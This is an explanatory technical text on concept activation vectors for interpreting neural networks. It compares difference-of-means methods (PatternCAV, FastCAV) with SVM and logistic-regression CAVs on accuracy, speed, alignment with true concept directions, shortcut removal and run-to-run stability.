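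A classifier CAV is a filter whose inputs are the numbers in a layer's activation instead of electrode readings. But TCAV uses it as a pattern, because it moves the activation along the vector and treats the result as the effect of adding the concept.

### From labels to activations

Pahde and colleagues brought the argument to CAVs. Where a classifier predicts the label from the activation, they predict the activation from the label. They look for the vectors $v$ and $b$ that minimise

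$$\sum_i \lVert a_i - t_i v - b \rVert^2 ,$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for a concept example and 0 for a random one. The minimising $v$ is the PatternCAV.

The problem splits into one ordinary line fit for each number in the activation. Each line's slope is the covariance of that number with the label, divided by the label's variance. If a share $p$ of the examples show the concept, the label's variance is $p(1-p)$ and its covariance with the activation is $p(1-p)\,\delta$. The $p(1-p)$ factors cancel, so $v = \delta$ exactly. This happens because the label has only two values, so the best-fitting line passes through the average of each group and its slope is the gap between them. Using labels of +1 and −1 halves the vector's length but doesn't change its direction.

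PatternCAV with yes-or-no labels is therefore the difference of means that Martin proposed in 2019, and Schnoor and colleagues credit both works in *α-TCAV*. FastCAV's vector is also the same difference, rescaled. The regression view adds a justification for using this vector and covers cases that a difference of two means can't handle, such as labels that record how much of a concept is present.

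Pahde and colleagues also show that rescaling an activation changes the two vectors in opposite ways. Multiplying one number in the activation by 10 multiplies the corresponding entry of the mean difference by 10, but divides the corresponding weight in an unpenalised logistic regression by 10. Suppose $\delta = (1, 1)$ and the spread is equal in every direction, so that both vectors point along (1, 1). After the first number is multiplied by 10, the mean difference is (10, 1) and the classifier's normal points along (0.1, 1), 79 degrees away.

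This affects TCAV because the gradient also changes. A logit with gradient (1, −0.5) in the old units has gradient (0.1, −0.5) in the new ones, although the network still computes the same function. Before either vector is scaled to unit length, the mean-difference vector gives a sensitivity of 0.5 in both sets of units, while the classifier's normal gives 0.5 in the old units and −0.49 in the new ones. A statement about what a network does should not depend on the units of its hidden layers, and the sign of the sensitivity along $\delta$ never depends on them. Rescaling the activations to a common range before training reduces the problem for classifiers, but according to Pahde and colleagues, people commonly skip this step.

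### Changing the examples

Martin's thesis, supervised by Adrian Weller and cited in later papers as Martin and Weller, compared ways of generating CAVs on Inception v3. He wanted TCAV scores that vary less from run to run, and CAVs and scores that change less when the training examples change. To test the second aim, he removed one training example, removed several, and added noisy ones. He found that the difference of means worked best for both aims.

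The four-point example shows one reason. If you remove the random image at (1, 1), the SVM's closest pair becomes (3, 1) and (1, 3), and its normal turns by 45 degrees. The difference of means turns by only 15 degrees, because every remaining image still contributes to it. But this advantage depends on which image you remove. Removing the concept image at (5, 1) turns the difference of means by 8 degrees and doesn't change the SVM's normal. Adding a concept image far from the boundary would also pull the concept mean towards it without affecting the SVM, so the difference of means has no special protection against outliers.

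The difference of means is still in use. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds saliency maps that show which concepts contributed to a prediction and where they appear in the image. It finds the concepts automatically, cuts out the image segments that show them, and computes each CAV as the mean activation of those segments minus the mean activation of segments showing other concepts. It cites Martin's robustness result as the reason for not training a classifier.

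### Known directions

To find out which vector is closer to the truth, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts that they could add to a picture or remove from it. They used three image collections:

- ISIC2019 has 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- The Pediatric Bone Age collection has 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which they divided into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the images in one group.
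- FunnyBirds is a generator of cartoon birds. They made ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape or a red wing, and chose the other parts at random. A network can only recognise a class by its defining part.

They fine-tuned a range of networks on these images, including VGG16, several ResNet and EfficientNet models, and a Vision Transformer. For each picture with the concept, they made a copy without it and took the difference between the two activations as the true concept direction for that picture. They then measured the average cosine similarity between these directions and each CAV. They compared PatternCAV with CAVs from an SVM and from logistic, ridge and lasso regression. (Lasso is a relative of ridge regression that sets many weights to zero.)

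PatternCAV was closer to the true direction than the SVM's vector in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on all three collections, and the other convolutional networks showed the same trend. The SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. As the algebra predicts, the vector that best separates the two sets is not the one that best matches the change from adding the concept.

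The alignment result is less surprising because the experiment's definition of the true direction favours the mean difference. Averaging the true directions over many pictures gives the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it, which is a difference of means computed from matched pairs. PatternCAV estimates nearly the same quantity from unmatched pictures. The definition is reasonable for TCAV, which is meant to measure what happens when the concept is added, and the experiment does confirm that the classifiers' divergence is large in real networks.

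Further checks support the distractor explanation. One used an artificial 1,024-dimensional space with one concept dimension, 100 distractors in random dimensions, and a rotated source of noise. PatternCAV stayed close to the concept, while the SVM's normal shifted with the angle of the noise. In the real networks, classifier CAVs deviated most in the highest-variance dimensions, but PatternCAV showed no such trend.

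PatternCAV also degraded less than the classifier CAVs when there were fewer concept images or some labels were wrong. The quality of the classifier CAVs fell rapidly as more labels were wrong. Wrong labels do less harm to PatternCAV because, if a fraction $q$ of the concept set consists of ordinary images, the mean difference shrinks to $(1-q)\,\delta$ on average but still points the same way.

### Effects on TCAV scores

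Pahde and colleagues first tested TCAV on a linear model with two inputs and a concept direction at right angles to the model's gradient, so the true sensitivity was zero. PatternCAV gave zero whatever the angle of the distractor, but the sensitivity measured with the SVM changed with that angle and could be positive or negative.

Pahde and colleagues tested the methods on real networks using FunnyBirds, where each class has only one reliable part. The score for that part should be far from 0.5, so they measured its distance from 0.5 and averaged it over the ten classes. PatternCAV reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and the classifier CAVs scored lower. On ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. In that network, the sensitivity was positive across the whole picture instead of concentrated on the relevant part, which made the total less vulnerable to noise.

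Most of the classifiers were still over 90% accurate on unseen images. For some wing concepts in VGG16, the SVM's sensitivity was positive on the wing itself, but small negative values elsewhere made the total negative. The usual advice is to check a CAV by its accuracy, but the vectors that gave misleading scores would pass that check.

However, the average distance from 0.5 shows only whether a method detects a consistent effect, not whether the effect has the right sign. A network that recognises a bird by its red wing should have a score near 1, but a score of 0, which would mean that the wing counts against the class, is just as far from 0.5.

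### Correcting a network that uses a shortcut

A more demanding test is to use the vector to change a network. Networks trained on the altered skin and hand images had learned to rely on the timestamp or the brightness, a shortcut that fails when the artefact appears on images of other classes. Pahde and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut with RR-ClArC, which continues training the network while penalizing the square of its sensitivity along the CAV.

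If the direction is wrong, a model can satisfy this penalty and still use the shortcut. In the worked example, a gradient of (1, 1.1) is at right angles to the discriminant, so the penalty would be zero, but the model's sensitivity to the concept, along (1, 0), would still be 1.

After the correction, they inserted the artefact into every test image and measured the accuracy:

| Network | Artefact | Uncorrected | SVM | Logistic regression | PatternCAV |
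|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50 | timestamp | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| ResNet50 | brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | timestamp | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vision Transformer | timestamp | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
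| Vision Transformer | brightness | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

PatternCAV was best or tied for best in seven of the eight rows. The improvement was large for VGG16 with timestamps, where accuracy before correction was 0.82 on clean images and 0.28 on stamped ones. A saliency method attributed 62% of that network's output to the timestamp before correction, 55% after correction with the SVM's vector and 26% after correction with PatternCAV. For the brightness shortcut in VGG16, correction with the SVM's vector reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.78 to 0.69, while correction with PatternCAV left it unchanged.

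In most other rows the advantage over logistic regression was a few percentage points, and for the Vision Transformer there was almost none. The choice of method also made little difference for real artefacts. When Pahde and colleagues pasted sticking plasters from ISIC2019 photographs onto the test images, VGG16 improved from 0.75 to 0.79 with PatternCAV and to 0.78 with the SVM. ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0 hardly relied on the plasters before correction, so there was little to correct.

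This is still the best evidence for the mean difference, because accuracy on the altered images doesn't depend on how anyone defines the true direction. The study of diabetic eye disease lacked this kind of test.

### When the concept set has something else in common

The mean difference averages out distractors only if they are equally common in both sets. If the striped pictures show grass more often than the random ones, grass becomes part of the vector, no matter how many pictures there are. A classifier may partly remove the grass component.

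Suppose stripes raise the first number in the activation by 1 and grass raises the second by 1. Grass appears in 80% of the striped pictures and 20% of the random ones, and each number also has noise with variance 0.1. The difference of means is (1, 0.6), 31 degrees from the pure stripe direction. Within each set, grass adds 0.16 to the variance of the second number, so $\Sigma$ has 0.1 and 0.26 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Fisher discriminant is proportional to (1, 0.23), only 13 degrees from the stripe direction. It gives grass less weight because grass is an unreliable sign of which set a picture came from.

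The classifier needs the exceptions to do this. If every striped picture had grass and no random picture did, the within-class variance from grass would vanish and both vectors would point along (1, 1). No method could determine from such examples whether stripes or grass was the intended concept.

Partial removal may not correct the TCAV score either. If the network uses only grass, with a gradient of (0, 1), the sensitivity is 0.51 along the unit mean difference and 0.22 along the unit discriminant. The second is closer to the correct value of 0, but both are positive, so both vectors give stripes a score of 1. A better remedy is to choose comparison pictures that have grass as often as the striped ones do. Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison set can substantially change the meaning of a CAV.

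### Reading a concept and moving along it

A classifier's normal is better for deciding whether a new input contains the concept, because it can cancel distractors. Pahde and colleagues recommend it for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which turn a network's activations into a list of concept readings and train a simple linear classifier on that list. The final classifier can compensate for a reading that mixes several directions, as long as the readings separate the examples well.

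The difference of means is the better choice for moving an activation or estimating the effect of moving it, provided that the two sets of examples differ in little besides the concept. These uses include computing TCAV's sensitivities, removing shortcuts, and steering language models. A TCAV study can use a classifier's accuracy on unseen examples to test whether the layer encodes the concept, and the difference of means to compute the sensitivities.

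## How much cheaper is averaging than training a classifier?

Testing 48 concepts in 11 layers with TCAV would require training 264,000 classifiers at Kim and colleagues' usual 500 runs per concept and layer. Activations have also grown. The last layer of EVA-02-L/14, a recent image model, outputs 1,049,600 numbers per image. At four bytes per number, the activations for 120 images take up about 500 megabytes of memory, and training a classifier may require reading them many times.

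Schmalwasser and colleagues designed FastCAV to cut this cost by replacing the classifier with an average.

### The algorithm

FastCAV starts from the flattened activations of a concept set and a random set.

1. Average all the activations, concept and random together, to get the global mean $m$.
2. Subtract $m$ from each concept activation.
3. Average the results.
4. Divide by the length of this average to get the CAV, $v$.
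5. Set the offset to $b = -v \cdot m$, so that an input counts as showing the concept if its activation lies further along $v$ than the global mean does.

The resulting direction is exactly that of the difference of means. With $n_c$ concept images and $n_r$ random ones, the global mean is

$$m = \frac{n_c\,\bar{a}_{\text{concept}} + n_r\,\bar{a}_{\text{random}}}{n_c + n_r},$$

and subtracting it from the concept mean gives

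$$\bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - m = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\,\bigl(\bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}}\bigr).$$

Because the fraction in front is positive, dividing by the length removes it. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue only that the two directions agree in expectation, for sets of equal size drawn from normal distributions, but the algebra holds without assuming equal sizes or normality.

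In the four-point example, the global mean is (2.5, 1.5) and the concept mean is (4, 1). Their difference is (1.5, −0.5), half of the (3, −1) that the difference of means gave. The threshold along the unit vector is 1.90. The concept images project to 2.53 and 4.43, above the threshold, and the random images project to 0.63 and 0, below it.

Martin's difference of means has no threshold. Adding one at the global mean turns the vector into a classifier whose accuracy one can measure. This threshold works best when the two sets are the same size, because the global mean is then halfway between the two set means. With three random images for every concept image, the global mean lies three quarters of the way from the concept mean to the random mean, so more random images fall on the wrong side. The direction is still correct, and moving the threshold to the midpoint of the two means solves the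 problem.

### Counting operations

Averaging $n$ activations of $d$ numbers each takes about $nd$ additions, so its running time is O($nd$), meaning it grows in proportion to $n$ times $d$. Training an SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example, takes O($Tnd$) time, where $T$ is the number of passes through the data. Exact SVM solvers take O($n^2 d$) time when there are more dimensions than examples.

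Averages can also be reused, which this comparison leaves out. With 48 concepts and 30 random sets, there are 1,440 pairs, and each pair needs its own classifier. But a set's mean is the same whichever set it is paired with, so a researcher can compute 78 means once and get all 1,440 vectors by subtraction. The researcher also doesn't have to store the activations, since a running total is enough to compute each mean.

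### Why an average might resemble an SVM

Schmalwasser and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect similar vectors from averaging and from training an SVM. They cite a 1999 result by Shashua that the normal to an SVM's boundary is the same as the Fisher discriminant computed from only the support vectors, which are the training examples that affect the boundary's position. If nearly every example is a support vector, the SVM's normal should be close to the Fisher discriminant for the whole dataset. If the activations also spread equally in every direction, that discriminant is the difference of means.

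They checked the premise about support vectors by training SVMs on 50 concept images and 50 random ones for each of 40 concepts, in the last layers of seven networks. On average, 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to nearly 100% of the random images were support vectors.

This makes the argument plausible but incomplete. An SVM's normal matches the difference of means only if the support vectors' weights are roughly equal within each set, and they can be very different. The assumption of equal spread is also strong, as Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments are therefore needed to show how similar the vectors are in practice.

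### The benchmark

Schmalwasser and colleagues took 48 concepts from Broden, a collection of images labelled with concepts. Each concept was a visual pattern, such as "striped" or "zigzagged", with 120 images. They used 60 images to compute the vector and the other 60 to measure accuracy. For each concept, they paired the same 60 images with 30 different sets of 60 random ImageNet photographs. They tested eight networks and ran both methods using only CPUs.

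The main results are averages over several layers of each network:

| Network | Numbers per activation | FastCAV time | SVM time | FastCAV accuracy | SVM accuracy | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 206,169 | 0.4 s | 44.7 s | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 341,197 | 1.1 s | 135.4 s | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 753,830 | 5.5 s | 269.6 s | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
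| RegNetY | 1,869,479 | 8.2 s | not finished | 0.90 | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | 140,560 | 1.1 s | 50.5 s | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 281,925 | 1.9 s | 69.0 s | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| EVA-G/14 | 696,298 | 4.7 s | 248.9 s | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 899,653 | 6.1 s | 301.6 s | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The times are per vector. The SVM run for RegNetY exceeded the limit of four days.

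Schmalwasser and colleagues report that FastCAV is 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. These figures match their separate results for the last layer before classification. In the table above, the speedup ranges from about 36 times for ViT-H/14-CLIP to about 123 times for ResNet50.

FastCAV was slightly more accurate than the SVM in every network with results for both methods, except ConvNeXt-XXL. The differences were small compared with the variation between concepts and layers. When only the last layers are compared, the SVM was more accurate by one or two percentage points in three of the eight networks.

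The cosine similarities mean that the two vectors are typically 26 to 36 degrees apart. In RegNetY's last layer, the similarity was only 0.675, an angle of about 48 degrees. Two random directions in spaces with this many dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the vectors have a lot in common. But they differ enough that swapping one for the other can easily change the sign of a sensitivity near zero.

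TCAV's conclusions nevertheless stayed much the same. When Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated some of Kim and colleagues' experiments on GoogLeNet, TCAV ranked polka dots and stripes above zigzags for ladybirds with both kinds of vector. They also tried both kinds in ACE, which cuts pictures of a class into segments, groups similar segments into candidate concepts and ranks them by TCAV score. The leading concepts looked alike, but FastCAV's scores were higher in all 12 reported cases, with the largest difference, 0.10, for police vans. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

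Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared the methods on a DenseNet-121 network fine-tuned on chest X-rays. They took the concepts, such as fluid around the lungs, from radiologists' written reports. FastCAV needed 0.006 seconds per vector, an SVM 0.439 and sparse logistic regression 6.37. Their accuracies were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.72 respectively, where guessing would give 0.5. All three were much less accurate on these concepts than on textures.

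### When the average fails

FastCAV and the SVM had similar average accuracy, but they sometimes differed widely on individual vectors. FastCAV was more accurate for 43.6% of the vectors, less accurate for 36.9% and equal for the rest. It led by more than 25 percentage points for 1.8% of the vectors and trailed by more than 25 points for 1%. In one layer of ViT-B/16, the SVM had an accuracy of 95% and FastCAV 55%, which is little better than guessing.

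Schmalwasser and colleagues think that the SVM wins by a large margin when the two means are close together compared with the spread of the sets. The arithmetic supports this. If both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and the estimated means are exact, the accuracy of the mean difference $\delta$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot \delta}{2\sqrt{\delta \cdot \Sigma\delta}}\right),$$

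where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. (For the general case, Schnoor and colleagues derive FastCAV's distribution and accuracy from the distribution of the activations.) In the earlier example with a distractor of variance 1, the formula gives 68%. If the distractor's variance is 100 instead, it gives 52%, while the Fisher discriminant still reaches 87% because it can subtract the distractor.

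A low FastCAV accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't encode a concept, so it is worth training at least one classifier before drawing that conclusion. The mean difference may still be the right direction for measuring sensitivity in a layer where FastCAV's accuracy is low.

### Does the speed-up depend on the classifier?

Schmalwasser and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with other classifiers on the same eight networks:

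| Method | Seconds per vector | Time relative to FastCAV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 0.005–0.039 | 1 | 0.83–0.97 |
| Ridge regression | 0.15–2.2 | 20–56 | 0.82–0.98 |
| SVM | 0.46–5.2 | 57–182 | 0.81–0.98 |
| Logistic regression | 6.5–11.5 | about 300–1,300 | 0.82–0.96 |
| Fisher discriminant | 3.4–55 | about 490–1,400 | 0.63–0.90 |

Ridge regression is the strongest alternative to FastCAV. It was faster than the SVM in every network and more accurate than FastCAV in six of the eight, usually by one to four percentage points, although it was six points worse on Inception v3. It takes a second or two per vector, which is a short time for someone who wants a good classifier.

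The Fisher discriminant was less accurate than FastCAV in seven networks. Schmalwasser and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumption of equal spread is necessary in practice. A simpler explanation is that there were too few images to estimate how activations vary across hundreds of thousands of dimensions. In ViT-B/16, the discriminant was the most accurate method, at 0.89 compared with 0.83 for FastCAV, so the spread of activations in that network contains useful information.

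The absolute times here are hard to reconcile with those in the main benchmark. For EVA-02-L/14, the SVM took 302 seconds per vector in the main benchmark and 1.5 seconds here, while FastCAV took 6.1 and 0.024 seconds. Schmalwasser and colleagues don't explain the difference. FastCAV is much faster in both experiments, but it saves a user about five minutes per vector in the main benchmark and only about 1.5 seconds here.

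The choice of solver also affects the comparison. Schmalwasser and colleagues timed three SVM solvers from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and used the fastest for their purposes, which was stochastic gradient descent. Training could in principle be faster still. The weights of a linear classifier with a squared penalty are always a weighted sum of the training activations, so training needs only the dot products between those activations. For 120 images with a million numbers per activation, the 7,260 dot products take under 8 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in about a second as a single matrix product. The remaining problem has only about 120 unknowns, however large the layer is. Averaging would still be faster, but by seconds rather than minutes.

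Tuning a classifier adds training time, which averaging avoids because it has no settings to tune. The Python toolkit detoxai, for example, tries ten penalty strengths for each SVM or ridge vector. With scikit-learn's usual five-fold cross-validation, that means 50 trainings, plus a final one with the best setting.

### Flattened or pooled activations

Much of the training time comes from flattening the activations into one long vector. EVA-02-L/14's last layer has about a million numbers, 1,024 at each of 1,025 positions. Averaging over the positions, called pooling, would leave 1,024. The time for stochastic gradient descent is proportional to the number of dimensions, so pooling would cut an SVM's training time in this layer from 252 seconds to about a quarter of a second. FastCAV would still be faster, but few users would notice the difference.

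Pooling discards information about where in the image something appears, which may matter for some concepts, but a single short vector per image is enough for many purposes. *SwordBench* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of concept vectors for image models, uses such vectors from the final layers of three networks, with 500 examples per set where there is enough data. It finds that a linear SVM separates concepts better than the alternatives. FastCAV's equal accuracy in the larger layers may therefore depend on having few images and very many dimensions, which leaves a classifier too little data to learn which variation to cancel.

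### The cost of running the network

Both methods also have to run every image through the network. Schmalwasser and colleagues don't report how long this takes, so its share of the total time is unknown. It only has to be done once, because the activations can be reused. Captum, for example, computes the activations for each concept and layer and then trains classifiers on them.

Suppose running all the images through ResNet50 takes 10 seconds. Computing a vector in the last layer then takes 13.8 seconds with the SVM and 0.3 seconds with FastCAV. The total time for one vector falls from 23.8 to 10.3 seconds, which is only 2.3 times faster. For 30 vectors, it falls from 424 to 19 seconds, or 22 times faster. With the shorter times from the second comparison, about 2.9 and 0.016 seconds per vector, the total is 1.3 times faster for one vector and 9 times faster for 30.

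TCAV also needs the gradients for every picture in the class, which take equally long to compute with either method. FastCAV therefore saves a lot of time in studies that repeat the calculation over many random sets, concepts and layers, but only a modest amount for someone who needs one vector. It is easy to adopt because Schmalwasser and colleagues distribute it as a replacement for Captum's default classifier.

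### Watching a network learn textures

To show what the speed allows, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet50 from scratch on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). After each epoch, they computed CAVs for Broden's textures at the end of each of the network's four blocks, using 100 random sets. For the 40 textures in their rankings, that is 1.44 million vectors. At the rates in the main benchmark, computing them one after another would take about six years with the SVM and 18 days with FastCAV. At the rates in the smaller comparison, it would take about 48 days with the SVM and six hours with FastCAV.

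The accuracy of the vectors and of the network itself rose during training. Both jumped every 30 epochs, when the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network, fell to a tenth of its previous value. Early and middle blocks encoded textures better than the last block, and the third block did best, which agrees with earlier work on other networks. The texture "lined" ranked near the top in every block, while another fell from first place in the first block to 32nd in the last.

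Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest that the network learns to use these concepts for its predictions, but the curves show only that the textures became easier to read from the activations as the network improved. Because FastCAV depends on the spread of the activations, its accuracy would also rise if a distractor shrank during training, even if a good classifier could have read the texture equally well from the start. Training classifiers at a few of the 90 epochs would distinguish these explanations with a small fraction of the compute needed to train them at every epoch.

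## How stable are the vector and the score?

Two people who test the same concept in the same network usually draw different random images, so they get different vectors and different TCAV scores. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. One would conclude from the first score that the concept supports the class, and from the second that it has no consistent effect.

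Using more images makes the vector more stable, but not always the score, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

### Two sources of error in the vector

Wenkmann and Garreau measure the variance of a CAV by the trace of its covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of its entries. The trace equals the average squared distance between each run's vector and the mean vector over many runs.

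For the difference of means, the variance follows from the rule that averaging $n$ independent values divides their variance by $n$. Let $\Sigma_c$ be the covariance of the concept activations and $\Sigma_r$ the covariance of the random ones. The mean of $n_c$ concept activations then has covariance $\Sigma_c/n_c$, and the mean of $n_r$ random activations has covariance $\Sigma_r/n_r$. The two sets are independent, so their errors add:

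$$\operatorname{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c} + \frac{\Sigma_r}{n_r}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(v) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_c}{n_c} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_r}{n_r}.$$

Schnoor and colleagues derive this formula and consider what happens when only the number of random images grows. The second term approaches zero, while the first does not change. Suppose both traces are 60 and each set has 60 images, so that the variance is 1 + 1 = 2. The variance falls to 1.1 with 600 random images and to 1.01 with 6,000, but never below 1. Using ten times as many random images as concept images therefore gives most of the possible reduction. Reducing the variance further requires collecting more concept images.

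Rerunning TCAV in the usual way doesn't reveal the concept-side error, because users normally keep the same concept images and redraw only the random ones. Every run therefore has the same error in its concept mean. With enough random images, the runs produce almost identical vectors, all pointing towards the average of these 60 striped pictures, which may differ from the average of striped pictures in general.

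### More random images

Wenkmann and Garreau fix the concept set and study how the vector's variance changes as the number of random images, $N$, grows. For the difference of means, the variance is exactly $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_r/N$, so doubling $N$ halves it.

Their main theorem extends the 1/N rule to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It needs four assumptions:

- Random activations surround the concept mean, meaning that a minimum share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
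- The classifier's offset $b$ falls as random images outnumber concept images, in such a way that $Ne^{b}$ approaches a constant.
- The weight vector approaches a fixed limit.
- Very large random activations are rare enough, which holds if the activations are bounded or normally distributed.

Under these assumptions, the difference between the weight vector and its limit, multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, approaches a normal distribution as $N$ grows. With a further technical condition, the vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$. The theorem gives the rate of convergence, but it relies on the third assumption to guarantee that the vector converges.

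The proof also contains a formula for the limit. If $a$ is a random activation and $\beta$ is the limiting weight vector, then

$$\beta \;\propto\; \bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[a\, e^{\beta\cdot a}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta\cdot a}]} .$$

The second term is a weighted average of the random activations, with the largest weights on those to which the classifier gives the highest probability of being the concept. With very many random images, the logistic CAV is therefore also a difference of means, one of them weighted. The concept images affect the CAV only through their average.

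The corresponding theorem for the SVM is less informative. It uses the average loss over all images, and the number of concept images is fixed, so their share of the loss goes to zero as $N$ grows. In the limit, the zero vector minimises the penalised loss, because the classifier can label everything "random" using only the offset. The variance of the weights could then shrink because the weights shrink, without the direction becoming more stable.

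The experiments cover four kinds of data:

- **Images.** They computed vectors for stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, MobileNetV3 and ViT-B/16.
- **Tables.** They trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and used "male" and "female" as concepts.
- **Text.** They used film reviews, a sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT, and the small chat model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct. The concepts were positive, negative and neutral adjectives.
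- **Images with text.** They used CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which process pictures and words together. For CLIP, the similarity between a zebra picture and the words "a photo of a zebra" took the place of a class logit.

For each $N$ between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors with different random examples and measured their variance, then repeated the whole procedure ten times. They conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N for every kind of data and every method. Their fitted curves support this much better for some methods than for others. Each curve has the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is a floor that more random images don't remove. For ResNet-50, the curves give these values:

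| Layer | Method | Variance at N = 10 | Variance at N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 | 21 times |
| 2 | logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7 times |
| 2 | SVM | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6 times |
| 3 | difference of means | 0.41 | 0.01 | 30 times |
| 3 | logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.08 | 7 times |
| 3 | SVM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.4 times |

If variance fell as 1/N, using 30 times as many random images would reduce it by a factor of 30. The difference of means comes close to this, as expected, because its formula is exact. The SVM's variance falls by only about a third, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the default SVM in the original TCAV code.

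The layer and the scaling of activations also affected the variation in the income network. A stronger penalty made logistic CAVs more stable, which is consistent with a strong penalty turning them towards the difference of means.

In another experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and kept the procedure for random examples fixed. Larger concept sets made the vectors more stable in all four kinds of data, as the first term of the variance formula predicts. They warn that a larger set can still be poor if its examples don't show the intended concept.

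### How similar are repeated vectors?

In their benchmark, Schmalwasser and colleagues paired the same concept images with 30 random sets and measured stability as the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the resulting vectors. On Inception v3, the average was 0.80 for FastCAV and 0.34 for the SVM, or angles of about 37 and 70 degrees.

FastCAV's high similarity is partly a result of reusing the concept images. Write a mean-difference vector as $\delta + e_c - e_r$, where $\delta$ is the true difference, $e_c$ is the error in the concept mean and $e_r$ is the error in the random mean. Independent errors in a space with very many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular to each other and to $\delta$. Two runs share $\delta$ and $e_c$ but have different $e_r$, so their cosine similarity is about

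$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert e_c\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert e_c\rVert^2 + \lVert e_r\rVert^2}.$$

If the "concept" images are just another random set, $\delta$ is zero and the two errors have about the same length, so the similarity is about 0.5 even though the concept is meaningless. A repeat similarity should therefore be compared with 0.5 instead of 0.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the similarity if the concept images were redrawn as well. The term $\lVert e_c\rVert^2$ then drops out of the numerator. If the sets have equal sizes and equal spread, a reported similarity of $c$ becomes $2c - 1$:

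| Network | SVM | FastCAV | FastCAV with new concept images (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ResNet50 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| RegNetY | – | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

These estimates are probably too low. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that images sharing a concept have more compact activations than random images, which would make $e_c$ smaller than $e_r$. The true values should lie between the last two columns. Even so, the vectors for ViT-H/14-CLIP may depend heavily on which 60 concept images the researcher chose.

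Schmalwasser and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between the methods. The concept set stays fixed, so FastCAV's vectors differ only through the estimate of the global mean. The SVM is retrained from scratch each time with stochastic gradient descent, which can return different weights even for identical images.

The solver's randomness can't easily explain the whole gap. On Inception v3, the similarity between an SVM vector and the FastCAV vector averages 0.898. If each SVM vector were a FastCAV vector plus independent solver noise, two SVM vectors would have a similarity of about 0.898 × 0.795 × 0.898 = 0.64. The measured value is 0.34, so the SVM is probably also more sensitive to the particular random images in each set.

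Wenkmann and Garreau tested the solver in their income network by changing the seed that sets the classifier's starting weights. They found that the variance curves for different seeds nearly overlapped and concluded that the choice of random examples is the main source of variation. But the overlap shows only that the amount of variation is about the same for every seed. Isolating the solver's contribution would require keeping the examples fixed and changing only the seed.

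High accuracy does not guarantee a stable direction. The SVM's vectors from repeated runs on Inception v3 were about 70 degrees apart, even though accuracy was 93%. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images per concept because accuracy stayed high above that number in three networks, but a stable direction may require more images.

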